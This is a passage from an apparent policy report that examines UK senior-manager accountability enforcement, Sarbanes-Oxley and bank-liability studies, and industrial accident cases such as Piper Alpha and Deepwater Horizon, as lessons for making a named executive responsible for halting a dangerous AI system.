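A firm must notify the regulator if it responds to a breach of the conduct rules by issuing a formal written warning, suspending or dismissing the person, or reducing or recovering their pay. In the regime's first four and a half years, the PRA received 16 such notifications about senior managers and 104 about staff under the Certification Regime. The firms it supervised had about 7,850 senior management functions, so it received roughly one notification about a senior manager a year for every 2,200 functions. The PRA thought the number looked modest but said it had no good way to estimate the right number.

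Firms were much more willing to cut bonuses. Between 2014 and 2018, they reported nearly 400 serious incidents after which they cut the variable pay of someone responsible. The two counts cover different periods and groups of staff, and a firm can cut a bonus without finding that anyone broke a conduct rule. But the gap suggests that firms find it easier to cut pay than to accuse a senior colleague of misconduct.

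The PRA could not confirm that the SM&CR had added to these pay cuts. The PRA's rules on withheld pay predated the regime, and firms would have reduced some bonuses anyway. Most firms said they considered a senior manager's responsibilities when setting pay, but usually as one of many items on a scorecard. Naming people had therefore not visibly changed their pay, which is one of the strongest incentives a company controls, although the figures cover only about two years before the regime began and three years after, so they can't rule out an effect. If the same happened at an AI developer, a named executive could have a new legal duty while still earning a bonus for keeping the system running.

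### How many senior managers regulators have punished

By late 2020, the PRA had investigated 26 individuals since January 2016, and 16 of those investigations were still open. The cases it had completed mainly concerned breaches of older rules, because investigations take a long time. At about the same time, Sheen's *SM&CR sparks just one enforcement action in nearly five years* reported 34 FCA investigations under the regime. By 2024, the FCA had opened 68 investigations into senior managers since 2017 and closed 35, according to City AM's *FCA under pressure to close cases into senior management*. Only two had led to final notices, which impose a penalty.

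The most detailed official count of investigations into senior managers comes from the FCA's answer to an information request in late 2024. The FCA opened 12 in 2022, 11 in 2023 and only one in the first ten months of 2024. It closed 32 over the whole period. In two of those, it had dropped the possible SM&CR breach before closing the case. Of the other 30, two ended in a fine or public reprimand and 28 ended with no formal action.

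Some of this reflects how the FCA chose its cases. HSF Kramer (2024), a law firm, reports that the FCA's chair told a House of Lords committee that enforcement staff had investigated "pretty much every case that comes in the door". A regulator that investigates nearly every case will close many of them because the manager did nothing wrong. The FCA's chief executive told the same committee that no more than a third of cases should end without action.

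Between November 2024 and July 2025, the FCA opened cases against seven senior managers, three of them chief executives, according to *A View From The Exchange* by the law firm Ashurst. Ashurst suspects from the managers' job titles that they worked at smaller firms. By 8 July 2025, the FCA had opened 98 investigations into suspected breaches of the conduct rules by staff at any level. These had led to eight fines, six of them with a ban, and 22 investigations were still open. About one in ten of the completed investigations had therefore led to a fine, not counting penalties that were or might soon be under appeal. Since 2022, the FCA had also imposed 26 sanctions under the older rules for conduct that the SM&CR would now cover.

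In the year to March 2026, the FCA fined 18 individuals a total of £7 million, compared with 13 individuals the year before, and issued 21 bans, down from 30. At the end of the year, it was investigating 218 individuals. But these figures include people such as insider dealers and unlicensed operators, so they can't show whether penalties for senior managers are becoming more common. In late 2024, only 23 of the several hundred individuals under FCA investigation were senior managers being investigated for SM&CR breaches.

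Linklaters, another law firm, once calculated that the FCA was investigating the holders of about 0.02% of senior management functions, or one in 5,000, at any one time. That figure covers all senior managers, most of whom have done nothing that would justify an investigation. An executive deciding whether to stop a system needs to know the chance of punishment for someone who waited too long, and no public record shows this.

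The FCA's 2024 figures allow a rough guess at how the risk of a penalty would affect the decision to halt. In the earlier model, the executive with protected pay would lose £100,000 from a false halt and £1 million from a penalty. If every missed halt led to an investigation, and 2 in 30 investigations led to a penalty, this executive would halt only if the probability of danger were above 60%. If only half of missed halts were investigated, the threshold would be 75%. A guilty executive under investigation surely faces a higher risk of a penalty than 2 in 30, because many of the managers whose cases the FCA closed were presumably innocent. But the executive would also have to allow for the chance that nobody detects the breach.

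Slow investigations weaken the threat further. Ashurst reports that the 101 investigations the FCA closed between November 2024 and July 2025 had lasted 62 months on average. An executive who ignored a warning today might expect to change jobs before the FCA reached a decision, although five years under investigation would be a punishment in itself. The FCA has since become faster in some cases. Between July 2024 and March 2026, ten of its operations reached a public outcome within 16 months.

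### What the punished managers had done

Jes Staley, who ran Barclays from 2015 to 2021, is the best-known person punished under the regime, and has been punished under it twice. In 2016, he tried to have the bank's security team identify the author of an anonymous letter to the bank that criticised a recruit he had known for years. The FCA and PRA fined him £642,430 in 2018 for failing to act with due skill and care, and Barclays cut his bonus by £500,000. The second case concerned a letter that Barclays sent to the FCA about Staley's relationship with Jeffrey Epstein, the convicted sex offender. In 2025, the Upper Tribunal, which hears challenges to the regulators' decisions, found that Staley had recklessly approved misleading statements in the letter. It upheld his ban from senior roles and set the fine at about £1.1 million, rather than the £1.8 million the FCA had sought.

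Only the Epstein case was about candour. In the whistleblower case, the regulators did not accuse Staley of dishonesty or of hiding anything from them. The whistleblower case is arguably more relevant to AI, because a chief executive who tries to identify who made a complaint discourages the warnings that any decision to halt a system depends on.

Most of the other prominent cases concern disclosure. Stephenson Harwood's *FCA Decision Notice in the case of Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor* describes several of them. Kristo Käärmann, the head of the payments company Wise, waited more than seven months before telling the FCA that the tax authority had penalised him, and paid a £350,000 fine. Fuenmayor, who runs a small investment bank, took two and a half years to tell the FCA about an American regulator's sanction against him, and did not report that his Venezuelan bank accounts had been frozen. The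 FCA decided in April 2026 to fine him £99,600, and he has challenged the decision.

| Conduct at issue | Senior people penalised |
|---|---|
| Withholding information from a regulator or misleading it | Staley (Epstein case); Käärmann; Fuenmayor, under challenge; two MUFG Securities executives |
| Trying to identify a whistleblower | Staley (2018 case) |
| Part in a pensions scandal | Paul Steel, a financial adviser |
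| Managing a risk badly | TSB's chief information officer |

This list overstates the pattern because Stephenson Harwood chose cases to illustrate the duty of disclosure. The case against the MUFG executives also concerned events in 2014, before the regime began.

The 23 investigations into senior managers that the FCA had open in late 2024 are a fairer sample, because nobody selected them to support an argument. The FCA had recorded 13 of them, a little over half, mainly as questions of honesty, integrity or reputation (seven), misleading statements (three), fraud against consumers (two) or non-disclosure (one). Another six fell under "senior manager failings" or "systems and controls", the categories most likely to include a manager who let a known risk continue. The other four concerned the handling of clients' money, personal misconduct and the suitability of a firm to hold a licence.

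Dishonesty and disclosure therefore account for most of the cases, but poor risk management is more common among the investigations than the famous penalties suggest. More recently, the law firm Howard Kennedy found that six of 23 new matters on an FCA list centred on individuals, for reasons ranging from suspected fraud to failures of personal oversight.

The FCA has also used the older rules against someone it accused of responding badly to a growing danger. In August 2025, it decided to fine the fund manager Neil Woodford nearly £5.9 million over his management of a fund that had run short of assets it could sell quickly. The FCA concluded that Woodford did not react appropriately as investors withdrew their money. He took the case to the Upper Tribunal.

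Disclosure cases are probably common partly because they are easier to prove. The regulator needs to show what the manager knew, when they knew it and that they didn't report it, and emails can often establish this. To punish a manager for letting a risk continue, the regulator must usually show that the manager didn't take reasonable steps, which is much more open to argument. A small number of these penalties is therefore weak evidence that managers rarely wait too long to act.

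An AI law could use this difference. In the invented case, a regulator would struggle to prove that the executive should have stopped the office agent at 30 flagged sessions rather than 60, but could easily prove that the executive had failed to report the first 11 by a fixed deadline. A duty to report would inform someone outside the company who might have the power to stop the agent, though reporting alone would not stop it.

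### Why there are so few penalties

Critics think the small number of penalties has weakened deterrence. Susan Hawley of Spotlight on Corruption, a campaign group, told City AM that the FCA was "still dropping the ball on its enforcement". According to the FCA, several respondents to the 2023 discussion paper also thought too few individuals had been punished, and worried that the threat of punishment would become less effective.

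The 2019 stocktake contains a hint that this had already begun. Some firms told the FCA that a culture of fear in the regime's early days had largely disappeared, and they credited a more open atmosphere at work and cooperative regulators. Another possible reason is that managers had noticed how few people were being punished.

Regulators have a different explanation. The PRA sees the regime mainly as a supervisory tool, and its letters to firms increasingly ask them to name the senior manager responsible for dealing with each risk. Sam Woods, who headed the PRA at the time, said in 2018 that supervisors would ask "which senior manager is on the hook" for each of their priorities. The enforcement statistics don't include managers who fix a problem after such a letter, or poor candidates who drop out before the regulator decides. In the year to September 2020, the PRA received 1,360 applications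 for senior roles and firms withdrew 98, but it had never formally rejected anyone.

Hickman and Brener's interviewees disagreed about whether low enforcement meant the regime was failing. They said the PRA engaged with firms more consistently than the FCA, which they criticised for having too few staff, too little expertise and rapid turnover. If the regime works mainly through supervision, that criticism is more worrying than the low number of fines. A new AI regulator would face the same problem, because it would have to hire people who could question a developer's named executive about a system the developer understands far better.

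Supervisors do get firms to stop activities. In the year to March 2026, firms agreed to 321 voluntary restrictions or other requirements at the FCA's request. One firm with weak controls against financial crime agreed to stop taking new clients while it improved them. The FCA also ordered BeAccount, an electronic money company, to stop providing payment services and return its customers' money.

These are real halt decisions, but they came from powers over firms. The FCA can also restrict a senior manager's approval without their consent, but did not do so in either of the last two years. Having a named person to call may well have sped up negotiations with firms. But the FCA could already restrict firms before the SM&CR existed, so the number of halts does not measure what personal accountability contributed.

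Other evidence could help to show whether the regime prevents misconduct or deters it only weakly. The FCA fined 16 firms in the year to March 2025 and seven in the year after. For each breach under the SM&CR, a researcher with access to the files could check who the responsible senior manager was, when they first heard of the problem and whether the regulator had examined their response. If many managers had waited for months and nobody had asked why, that would support the critics. The lack of personal penalties would look reasonable if most had acted promptly and their firms had broken the rules anyway.

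Fined firms, however, are the ones where prevention failed. A better test would also include problems that never led to a fine, and would measure the time between the first warning and the firm stopping the activity. It could compare banks, which the regime covered from March 2016, with most firms supervised only by the FCA, which it covered from December 2019. If personal accountability makes firms stop activities sooner, banks should have become faster at doing so between those dates, relative to the other firms. Insurers would be less useful because an interim regime already covered their senior managers.

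Even if banks clearly improved, either fear of penalties or supervision could be the cause. Researchers could look at what happened after a widely reported penalty for acting too slowly. If managers in similar jobs then stopped risky activities sooner, while their contact with supervisors stayed the same, fear of penalties would be the more likely cause. If delays instead varied with how often supervisors called, and hardly at all with news of penalties, an AI regulator would do better to spend its money on supervisors than on prosecuting executives.

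## Statistical studies of executives' personal liability

Nobody appears to have published a study comparing firms under the SM&CR with similar firms outside it. Economists have made such comparisons for other laws that put executives' money or freedom at risk. The strongest evidence comes from nineteenth-century New England, where bankers with less to lose took more risks and were slower to admit losses. There are many more studies of Sarbanes-Oxley, but they are hard to interpret because the Act changed so much at once.

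### How investors reacted to sworn accounts

In June 2002, a month before Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley, the SEC ordered the chief executives and chief financial officers of 947 companies with revenues above $1.2 billion to swear that their recent accounts were accurate, or to explain under oath why they could not. Most had until 14 August. Because the order required little beyond signatures, researchers can use it to study the effect of signing. They have done so mainly through share prices, estimating how a company's shares normally move with the market and attributing any further gain or loss on the day of signing to the signature.

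*Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found no such effect among the 688 companies with the August deadline, whether or not their executives signed. Share prices respond only to news, so this doesn't prove the signatures were worthless. More than 95% of the companies certified on time, and the rest were bankrupt or already had well-publicised accounting problems.

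*Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle, 2003) examined 40 companies that own banks. Outsiders find it hard to judge what a bank's loans are worth, so they might learn more from a bank executive's oath than from a manufacturer's. On the day each company certified its financial statements, its shares gained an average of 0.2% to 0.3% more than expected, which could easily be chance. But the first two to certify, on 31 July, gained more than 2%, and the others also rose that day, as if investors had concluded that the rest would sign too. The gains on 31 July and on each company's own signing day total 0.85% to 1%.

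The result depends heavily on 31 July, the day after the President signed Sarbanes-Oxley, so investors may have been reacting to the Act. Hirtle addresses this well by looking at the next 25 largest bank companies, which were subject to the Act but too small for the SEC's order. Their shares showed no significant gain on the same dates, while those of the smaller companies that had to certify under the order gained significantly. The Act could still explain the difference if investors expected it to help the companies under the order more than the others.

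The disagreement extends beyond banks. *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (2006) reports average share-price gains for certifying companies generally, in contrast to Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem. Even if investors did value the oath, a higher share price does not show that any executive checked the accounts more carefully before signing, so a small and disputed gain is very weak evidence about how executives behave.

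### Why certification is hard to isolate

Researchers need to follow companies for longer to learn whether signing changes behaviour, but by then the rest of Sarbanes-Oxley was in force. The Act created a new regulator for auditors, restricted the other services that auditors could sell to their clients, gave independent directors control of the audit, and lengthened prison sentences for fraud. Section 404 made managers assess their company's financial controls every year and required the outside auditor to check that assessment. If companies reported more honestly after 2002, any of these changes could be responsible.

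The Act also applied to every US public company, so researchers had no similar American companies to compare them with. The technology bubble had just burst, Enron and WorldCom had collapsed, and the stock exchanges were tightening their own rules for boards. These events gave executives reasons to be careful in 2002, whether or not they had to sign a new certificate.

Researchers can partly isolate the effect of section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which requires companies' financial controls to be tested and audited, because small companies were allowed to comply later. It took effect in 2004 for companies whose publicly traded shares were worth more than $75 million, while smaller companies had until the end of 2007. This is the cleanest comparison anyone has found in the Act, but it cannot show the effect of making the chief executive sign, because executives in both groups were signing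 the same personal certificates.

### Moving the manipulation elsewhere

Managers can raise reported profits in two ways. They can change the estimates in the accounts, for example by assuming that more customers will pay their bills. Or they can change what the business does, by cutting research, offering discounts to bring sales forward, or producing more goods than they need so that each one carries a smaller share of the factory's fixed costs. Accountants call the second method "real earnings management". It can do the company more harm, but auditors find it harder to object to.

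Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008), in *Real and Accrual-based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods*, tracked both methods of earnings management at 8,157 non-financial companies from 1987 to 2005. For each industry and year, they estimated the normal size of a company's accounting adjustments from its sales growth and its property and equipment. They treated any difference from that estimate as a sign of manipulation. They used similar calculations to look for unusual spending, production and cash flow.

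Manipulation through accounting estimates grew steadily until it peaked during the scandals of 2000 and 2001. It fell significantly after the Act, mainly because companies made fewer adjustments that raised profits. Real earnings management declined before the Act and rose after it. Companies that had only just met an important profit target showed the same switch.

If the Act caused this change, some executives responded to the threat of punishment by switching to manipulation that was harder to detect. But the study compares one period with another and has no comparison group of companies that were not subject to the Act. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that bad publicity and the prosecution of prominent executives could also explain the fall. Their combined measure of real earnings management is also questionable because it adds unusual production to unusual spending. Overproduction raises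 the total while cuts to research lower it, so the two can offset each other.

Later researchers have only partly confirmed the switch. Pincus, Wu and Hwang (2020), in *Did Accrual Earnings Management Decline and Real Earnings Management Increase Post-SOX?*, found support for many of the original conclusions, but they also found that both trends depend on some choices of method and that the trade-off between the two kinds of manipulation weakened after the Act. *Earnings management in the short- and long-term post-regulation periods* contradicts the finding of a switch, reporting that real earnings management fell after the reforms and stayed lower, while manipulation of the estimates fell at first and then returned to its old level.

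Even the possibility of this switch matters for the design of an AI law. If an executive had to certify the results of a fixed set of safety tests, the developer could improve those results by training the system on similar tests, which might leave it just as dangerous in use. A duty that covers the system's behaviour after release would be harder to satisfy this way.

### Did American companies become too cautious?

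*Sarbanes-Oxley and Corporate Risk-Taking* (Bargeron, Lehn and Zutter, 2010) compared US companies with British and Canadian companies that had no US listing, using data from 1994 to 2006. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the American companies cut their spending on research, buildings and equipment relative to the others. They also held more cash, and their share prices fluctuated less. The changes were larger at big companies and at those that had spent heavily on research. An earlier version of the study covered 4,239 American and 989 British companies, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Research Attributes R&D Spending Restraint to SOX* (2007).

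The comparison between countries assumes that corporate risk-taking would have followed the same trend in each of them without the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Charles Calomiris, an economist at Columbia University, suggested in PropertyCasualty360's *SOX Lowers Risk Appetite, Study Finds* (2007) that British companies might simply have become more willing to take risks. In the same article, Lehn attributed the difference to the Act combined with America's readiness to sue. The study is also a poor test of personal certification, because Canada introduced its own executive certificates in 2004.

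The timing raises a more serious doubt. *Has Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act Discouraged Corporate Investment?* (Albuquerque and Zhu, 2018) re-examined these results and found that the American decline had begun in 1999, three years before Congress passed the Act. The paper also compared 455 small American companies on either side of the $75 million line between 2002 and 2005. The companies that had to comply with section 404 increased their investment more than the others, and they obtained larger bank loans with less collateral.

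Albuquerque and Zhu argue that fixed compliance costs should hurt small companies most, so finding no harm among them suggests that larger companies were not harmed either. That is reasonable for fixed costs, but Bargeron and colleagues found the largest effects at big, complex companies. Studies of the $75 million threshold also disagree. *SOX Section 404 and Corporate Innovation* (2019) reports that companies subject to section 404 produced significantly fewer patents than those that could delay compliance. These findings may both be right, because a company can spend more on research and equipment while avoiding the most unusual projects.

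Litvak's *Defensive Management* (2014) uses a better method to study the Act as a whole. Foreign companies whose shares trade on the main US exchanges had to obey the Act, while those whose shares trade in the US only over the counter or among large institutions did not. Litvak paired each company with a similar one from its own country that had no US trading, and measured how the difference in risk between the two changed after the Act. This pairing removes most of the effect of events in the home country. Litvak then compared the change for companies under the Act with the change for those outside it, which removes the effect of anything that influenced all foreign companies trading in the US.

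Companies under the Act became significantly less risky by several measures, including debt and share volatility, and risk fell more among fast-growing companies. The main weakness is that companies choose where to list, so those on the major exchanges may have responded differently to the events of 2002 even without the Act. But this is stronger evidence of a general increase in caution than the comparison between countries.

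| Study | Groups compared | Result | Did personal certification differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargeron and colleagues | US companies with British and Canadian ones | Less investment, more cash | Partly, along with the rest of the Act |
| Litvak | Foreign companies under the Act with those outside it | Less risk | Yes, along with the rest of the Act |
| Albuquerque and Zhu | Small US companies on either side of $75 million | No fall in investment | No |
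| *SOX Section 404 and Corporate Innovation* | US companies on either side of $75 million | Fewer patents | No |

Litvak uses "defensive management" to mean the excessive caution and bureaucracy with which managers try to avoid lawsuits and investigations, such as redundant meetings, unnecessary outside opinions and extra layers of approval. Managers can also use these to put off a decision, so a company could become more cautious about starting projects and slower to stop one that was going wrong. The studies cannot show whether this happened, because investment and share prices don't show how long a decision took.

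Hillier (2021), in *How did the Sarbanes–Oxley Act affect managerial incentives?*, suggests that executives became more cautious both because companies had changed how they paid them and because executives had begun to respond differently to pay that rewards risk. This fits the earlier incentive model, in which the same bonus has less influence on an executive who also faces a penalty.

Formal compliance can also protect an executive. *The certification effect of new legislation* reports that companies temporarily exempt from a key part of Sarbanes-Oxley became 45% more likely to replace their chief executive after having to correct their published profits. The study attributes this to other companies looking legitimate because they met the full standard, which reduced the pressure to replace theirs. An AI developer that had passed every required audit might similarly find it easier to keep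 an executive who had ignored a warning.

### New England bankers and their wives' property

The clearest evidence on personal liability comes from a change in family law. Under common law, a husband gained control of much of his wife's property when they married, and his creditors could take it. During the nineteenth century, the New England states passed laws that protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors. A banker who married after his state changed the law therefore had less household property at risk than one who married before, even if they ran similar banks.

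*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) used this difference to study banks between 1867 and 1880. A banker's household could lose heavily if the bank failed, partly because shareholders in national banks had "double liability". They could lose their investment and also have to pay up to the face value of their shares.

In an invented example, two bankers each have $5,000 in savings and a wife who brought $20,000 to the marriage. Both banks fail, and each man owes $10,000 on his shares. The one who married under the old law pays in full, because his creditors can reach his wife's money. The other married under the new law, so he loses his $5,000 and his wife keeps her $20,000. If the banks had prospered, the two men would have gained equally.

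Banks run by men who had married after a change in the law borrowed more relative to their capital. They made more risky and fraudulent loans and delayed recognising their losses. When the Long Depression began in 1873, they lost more capital and more deposits. The effects were greatest where the law had protected the most wealth, as one would expect if liability was the cause. Koudijs and colleagues found no evidence that the weaker liability brought more investment to the surrounding counties, so the extra risk had no obvious local benefit.

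The main threat to the inference is that bankers did not marry at random dates. Those who married later were usually younger, and young bankers may be reckless for other reasons. A wealthy family might also have been more willing to accept a risk-loving son-in-law once the law protected their daughter's money. The states changed their laws at different times, which makes it easier to separate the effect of the law from that of a banker's generation. The link with the amount of protected wealth also helps, since youth alone would not explain it. But neither fully rules out that wealthy women married different kinds of men after the reforms.

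In New England, bankers with more of their own household's money at risk were less likely to delay recognising losses. Of the findings, this is the closest to a decision to stop an AI system. A banker who admits that a loan has gone bad has to accept a visible loss now, but he can instead renew the loan and hope that the borrower recovers. An executive who suspects a problem with an AI system faces a similar choice between a certain loss today and a possible disaster later.

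That finding conflicts with the experiment described earlier, in which people with insecure jobs stuck with a failing policy, but the two penalties worked differently. The New England banker's loss grew with the bank's losses, so facing a problem early could save him money. An executive who expects to lose their job for admitting any mistake gains little from admitting it early. This is a reason to make a penalty depend on how long an executive waited after a warning, and to be much more lenient with one who stopped the system promptly.

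### Double liability and Nevada

Double liability itself provides more evidence, because American states had different liability rules for the banks they chartered. In *The impact of contingent liability on commercial bank risk taking* (1998), Esty found that banks under stricter liability held a smaller share of risky assets and were less likely to buy more of them when their finances worsened. The second result matters because owners of a failing bank with limited liability are strongly tempted to gamble, as they keep any winnings while creditors bear most of the further losses.

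*Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* (Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues, 2021) compared about 4,200 state-chartered banks of similar size in neighbouring states during the Great Depression. Banks whose shareholders had only limited liability were 29% more likely to get into distress. States that imposed tougher liability may also have regulated their banks better in other ways, but the result held in a check for this using national banks, which followed the same rules everywhere.

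Grossman's *Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking* (2001) found that double liability restrained banks' risk-taking in ordinary times but not during the most severe financial stress. The Depression study seems to contradict this, although it compares closer neighbours and measures bank distress rather than the risks banks chose.

Double liability fell on shareholders, many of whom had no part in running the bank. At small banks the managers were often large shareholders, but elsewhere shareholders had to influence the managers by choosing or supervising them. The results therefore support making someone with influence bear the losses, but they do not show that a single named executive is the best choice.

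In 2001, Nevada largely freed directors and officers of companies incorporated there from liability for damages to the company or its shareholders, unless they had committed fraud, intentional misconduct or a knowing violation of the law. Barzuza and Smith (2014), in *What Happens in Nevada?*, found that Nevada companies were 30% to 40% more likely than others to publish accounts that they later had to correct.

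Much of that gap probably reflects which companies choose Nevada. A founder who expects to need protection from lawsuits has a reason to incorporate there. Barzuza and Smith found only some evidence that the law itself made companies misreport. *Litigation Risk and Agency Costs* (Donelson and Yust, 2014) partly addressed this problem by following companies through the change in the law. It found that Nevada companies lost value and performed worse after the change. However, the change came during the technology bust and a year before Sarbanes-Oxley, both of which may have affected Nevada's many small companies differently from other companies.

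Nevada removed liability for carelessness but kept it for knowing wrongdoing. The UK duty of responsibility and section 906 differ in much the same way. If Donelson and Yust are right, liability for carelessness benefited shareholders, although a company's performance is weak evidence of how safe its products are.

### British pay rules

The comparison suggested earlier, between banks and the British firms that came under the SM&CR later, would be hard to do well. Banks came under it three months before the Brexit referendum, which threatened an international bank far more than a local mortgage adviser, and the other firms came under it just before the pandemic. If British banks were compared with banks elsewhere in Europe, the effect of the SM&CR would be even harder to separate from that of Brexit.

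The most closely related statistical work is on bankers' pay. After the financial crisis, the UK's Remuneration Code made large banks hold back part of their senior staff's bonuses for several years. In *Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk*, Kleymenova and Tuna (2021) compared UK banks with companies that the code did not cover. They found that the banks posed less risk to the financial system after the change, but more of their chief executives left. New capital rules and closer supervision were introduced in the same years, so it is uncertain how much the pay rules contributed.

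Withheld pay resembles personal liability because an executive can lose money if a decision turns out badly. But the code did not make anyone answerable for a defined area, so even if every manager had a bonus withheld, each could still leave a decision to the others.

The EU's cap on bonuses is an even less direct comparison. Since 2014, it has limited a senior banker's bonus to the size of their fixed pay, or twice that with shareholders' approval. Many banks compensated by raising fixed pay, which an executive usually keeps even after a disaster. The UK removed its cap in October 2023, so economists can compare British banks with those in the EU, where the cap remains.

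It is hard to predict how removing the cap on bankers' bonuses should affect risk, because larger bonuses reward executives for taking risks but also give a bank more pay to withhold if something goes wrong. The effect of the announcement is also hard to isolate, because the government made it in the "mini-budget" of September 2022, which threw British bond markets into turmoil. British banks were under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR) both before and after the change, so comparing the two periods cannot isolate the effect of naming an individual.

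### From cautious companies to halt decisions

The Sarbanes-Oxley studies are more relevant to releasing an AI system than to stopping one. Spending less on new projects is like refusing to approve a release, and that kind of caution does not necessarily make anyone quicker to withdraw a product already in use.

The banking studies are closer to the decision to stop an AI system, because they include what managers did after loans had started to go bad. But the penalties were much more certain than those under modern regimes. A shareholder under double liability owed the money when the bank failed, and nobody had to prove carelessness. A lawmaker who copied the UK duty, which requires proof of fault, should therefore not expect effects as strong as those in New England.

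An AI developer might keep the gains from a dangerous system while strangers suffer most of the harm, to a greater degree than a New England banker could with a bad loan. Bank failures hurt shareholders, depositors and borrowers, and the loss could be counted in dollars. A dangerous AI system could injure people with no connection to the company, which makes the earlier problem of executives who cannot pay for the harm much worse.

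All these studies measure accounts, investment, patents, share prices, loans or bank failures. None records when someone was first warned about an activity and when, if ever, they stopped it. A bank's total risk could fall because its managers approved fewer bad loans, even if they were as slow as before to close a failing business.

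## Cases in which a named person could stop a dangerous system

Accident investigators often record the warnings and delays that the statistical studies leave out. Four well-documented cases come from oil drilling, share trading and banking. In each, a law or company rule put a named person in charge of something important but did not clearly give that person the duty to order a halt.

### Piper Alpha

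British law has put one person in charge of each offshore oil platform since the early 1970s. The drilling rig Sea Gem had collapsed in 1965, killing 13 people, and the inquiry called for someone with unquestioned authority on every rig. Parliament responded with the *Mineral Workings (Offshore Installations) Act 1971*, which created the post of installation manager, with powers that Barrell (1992) compares to those of a ship's master. The manager was responsible for safety on the platform and had authority over everyone aboard. In a life-threatening emergency there, the manager could take any measures necessary, even ones that regulations under the Act otherwise prohibited.

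At about 10 p.m. on 6 July 1988, leaking gas condensate exploded on Piper Alpha, a platform that Occidental operated north-east of Aberdeen, and the disaster killed 167 people. Two other platforms, Claymore and Tartan, were sending oil into the same pipeline to shore. A valve on Piper Alpha apparently failed to close tightly, so their oil flowed back and fed the fire. The managers of both platforms knew shortly before 10.20 that Piper Alpha was burning, but they decided to keep producing until they had orders from Aberdeen. Tartan began shutting down its oil production at about 10.40 and Claymore at about 11, according to Macleod and Richardson's *Piper Alpha* (2018). The Lloyd's Market Association (2025) puts Claymore's shutdown 55 minutes after the first explosion.

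Macleod and Richardson think that stopping the oil sooner would probably have made a difference, because the burning oil heated Piper Alpha's gas pipelines until they burst. But they consider the platform doomed once the first gas line burst, at about 10.20. The two managers therefore had only minutes in which a halt might have saved it, and most of Claymore's delay came after the line burst.

Both managers had the power to stop their own production, but the Act did not clearly require them to do so to protect another platform. Its general safety duty covered the manager's own installation, and its prison sentence of up to two years applied to endangering that installation's stability. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found that the managers were unprepared for an emergency on a platform linked to theirs. An AI law could leave the same gap if it made an executive answer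 for a model only on the developer's own service, even though thousands of other companies had built the model into their products.

The managers also worked in an industry that valued production. *Selecting Managers for a Hazardous Environment*, a study of 38 oil and gas companies in the UK, found that the companies wanted installation managers who could take command but chose them mainly on past performance. The psychologist Rhona Flin says in Newswise's *Oil platform managers competence is key to containing damage during crises* that managers regard handling a crisis as a minor part of the job. Piper Alpha usually closed for three to six weeks in summer while its safety valves were tested. Steve Rae, a survivor, told a National Academies workshop that Occidental did not consider closing it in 1988 because demand and cash flow were too high. A manager who had seen the company skip a planned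 shutdown had little reason to think it would welcome an unplanned one.

On Piper Alpha itself, a control room operator pressed the emergency stop immediately after the explosion. The platform's manager, who died, never ordered an evacuation. The fire pumps had to be started by hand, because the crew switched them to manual whenever divers were in the water, and nobody could reach them. The Oil & Gas Journal (1990) reported that this practice had continued despite a recommendation to change it. Macleod and Richardson suggest that people found it easier to imagine a pump sucking in a diver than a fire endangering all 226 people aboard.

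### Deepwater Horizon

Two people shared command of the Deepwater Horizon, a floating rig that was drilling the Macondo well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico. Jimmy Harrell, the installation manager, was in charge while the rig was attached to the well. Curt Kuchta, the captain, was in charge when it was moving or in an emergency. Both worked for the rig's owner, Transocean. In 2011, a US Coast Guard investigation concluded that command was divided this way because the Marshall Islands, where the rig was registered, had misclassified it.

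On 20 April 2010, oil and gas surged up the well, and the explosions that followed killed 11 people. The rig's emergency disconnect system was supposed to cut the drill pipe, seal the well and release the rig. Drilling mud began spilling onto the deck about nine minutes before the first explosion, but the crew tried to control the well by other means. Nobody pressed the disconnect button until about seven minutes after the explosion.

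According to the national commission that President Obama appointed, Christopher Pleasant, who supervised the underwater equipment, was on the bridge and ready to disconnect. The captain agreed, but someone shouted that Pleasant needed the installation manager's approval. Harrell, dazed and partly blinded by the blast, then arrived and gave it. Pleasant testified that the captain had at first told him to calm down because they were not disconnecting. When Pleasant pressed the button, the control panel indicated that the system had worked, but the rig stayed attached, probably because the explosions had damaged the cables to the seabed. Pressing it before the explosions would have been more likely to work, though the pressure in the well may already have bent the pipe too far for the blades to cut it cleanly.

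The Coast Guard concluded that command did not pass to the captain immediately, and that the confusion may have affected the decision to disconnect. The rig had exactly one commander at every moment under its rules, which should have kept responsibility from being divided. But a rule that transfers authority when an emergency begins works only if everyone agrees that it has begun, and recognising the emergency is often the hardest part of deciding to halt. If an AI developer's product head were in charge of a model in normal times and the safety head took over in a crisis, the two could lose hours arguing about whether sixty flagged sessions were a crisis.

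The crew had an earlier chance to stop that evening, when they tested whether cement had sealed the well and the pressure readings indicated that it had not. BP's two supervisors on the rig, Donald Vidrine and Robert Kaluza, accepted a mistaken explanation for the readings. Wyman Wheeler, a Transocean supervisor, was convinced that something was wrong, but his shift ended and the work continued. BP and Transocean had told everyone on the rig that they could stop unsafe work, but that right did little good when the people with doubts thought somebody more senior had explained those doubts away.

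### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, one of the largest share-trading firms in the United States, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had installed new trading software on seven of eight servers but missed the last one. When the market opened, that server began running an obsolete program that kept sending orders without registering that earlier ones had gone through. As a result, 212 customer orders led to more than four million trades.

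Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error. Nobody acted on them, because the firm had not designed them as alarms. Once trading went wrong, the technology staff tried to find the fault while the system was still connected to the market. They removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers run the obsolete program too. Knight had no written procedure for such an incident and no guidance on when to disconnect.

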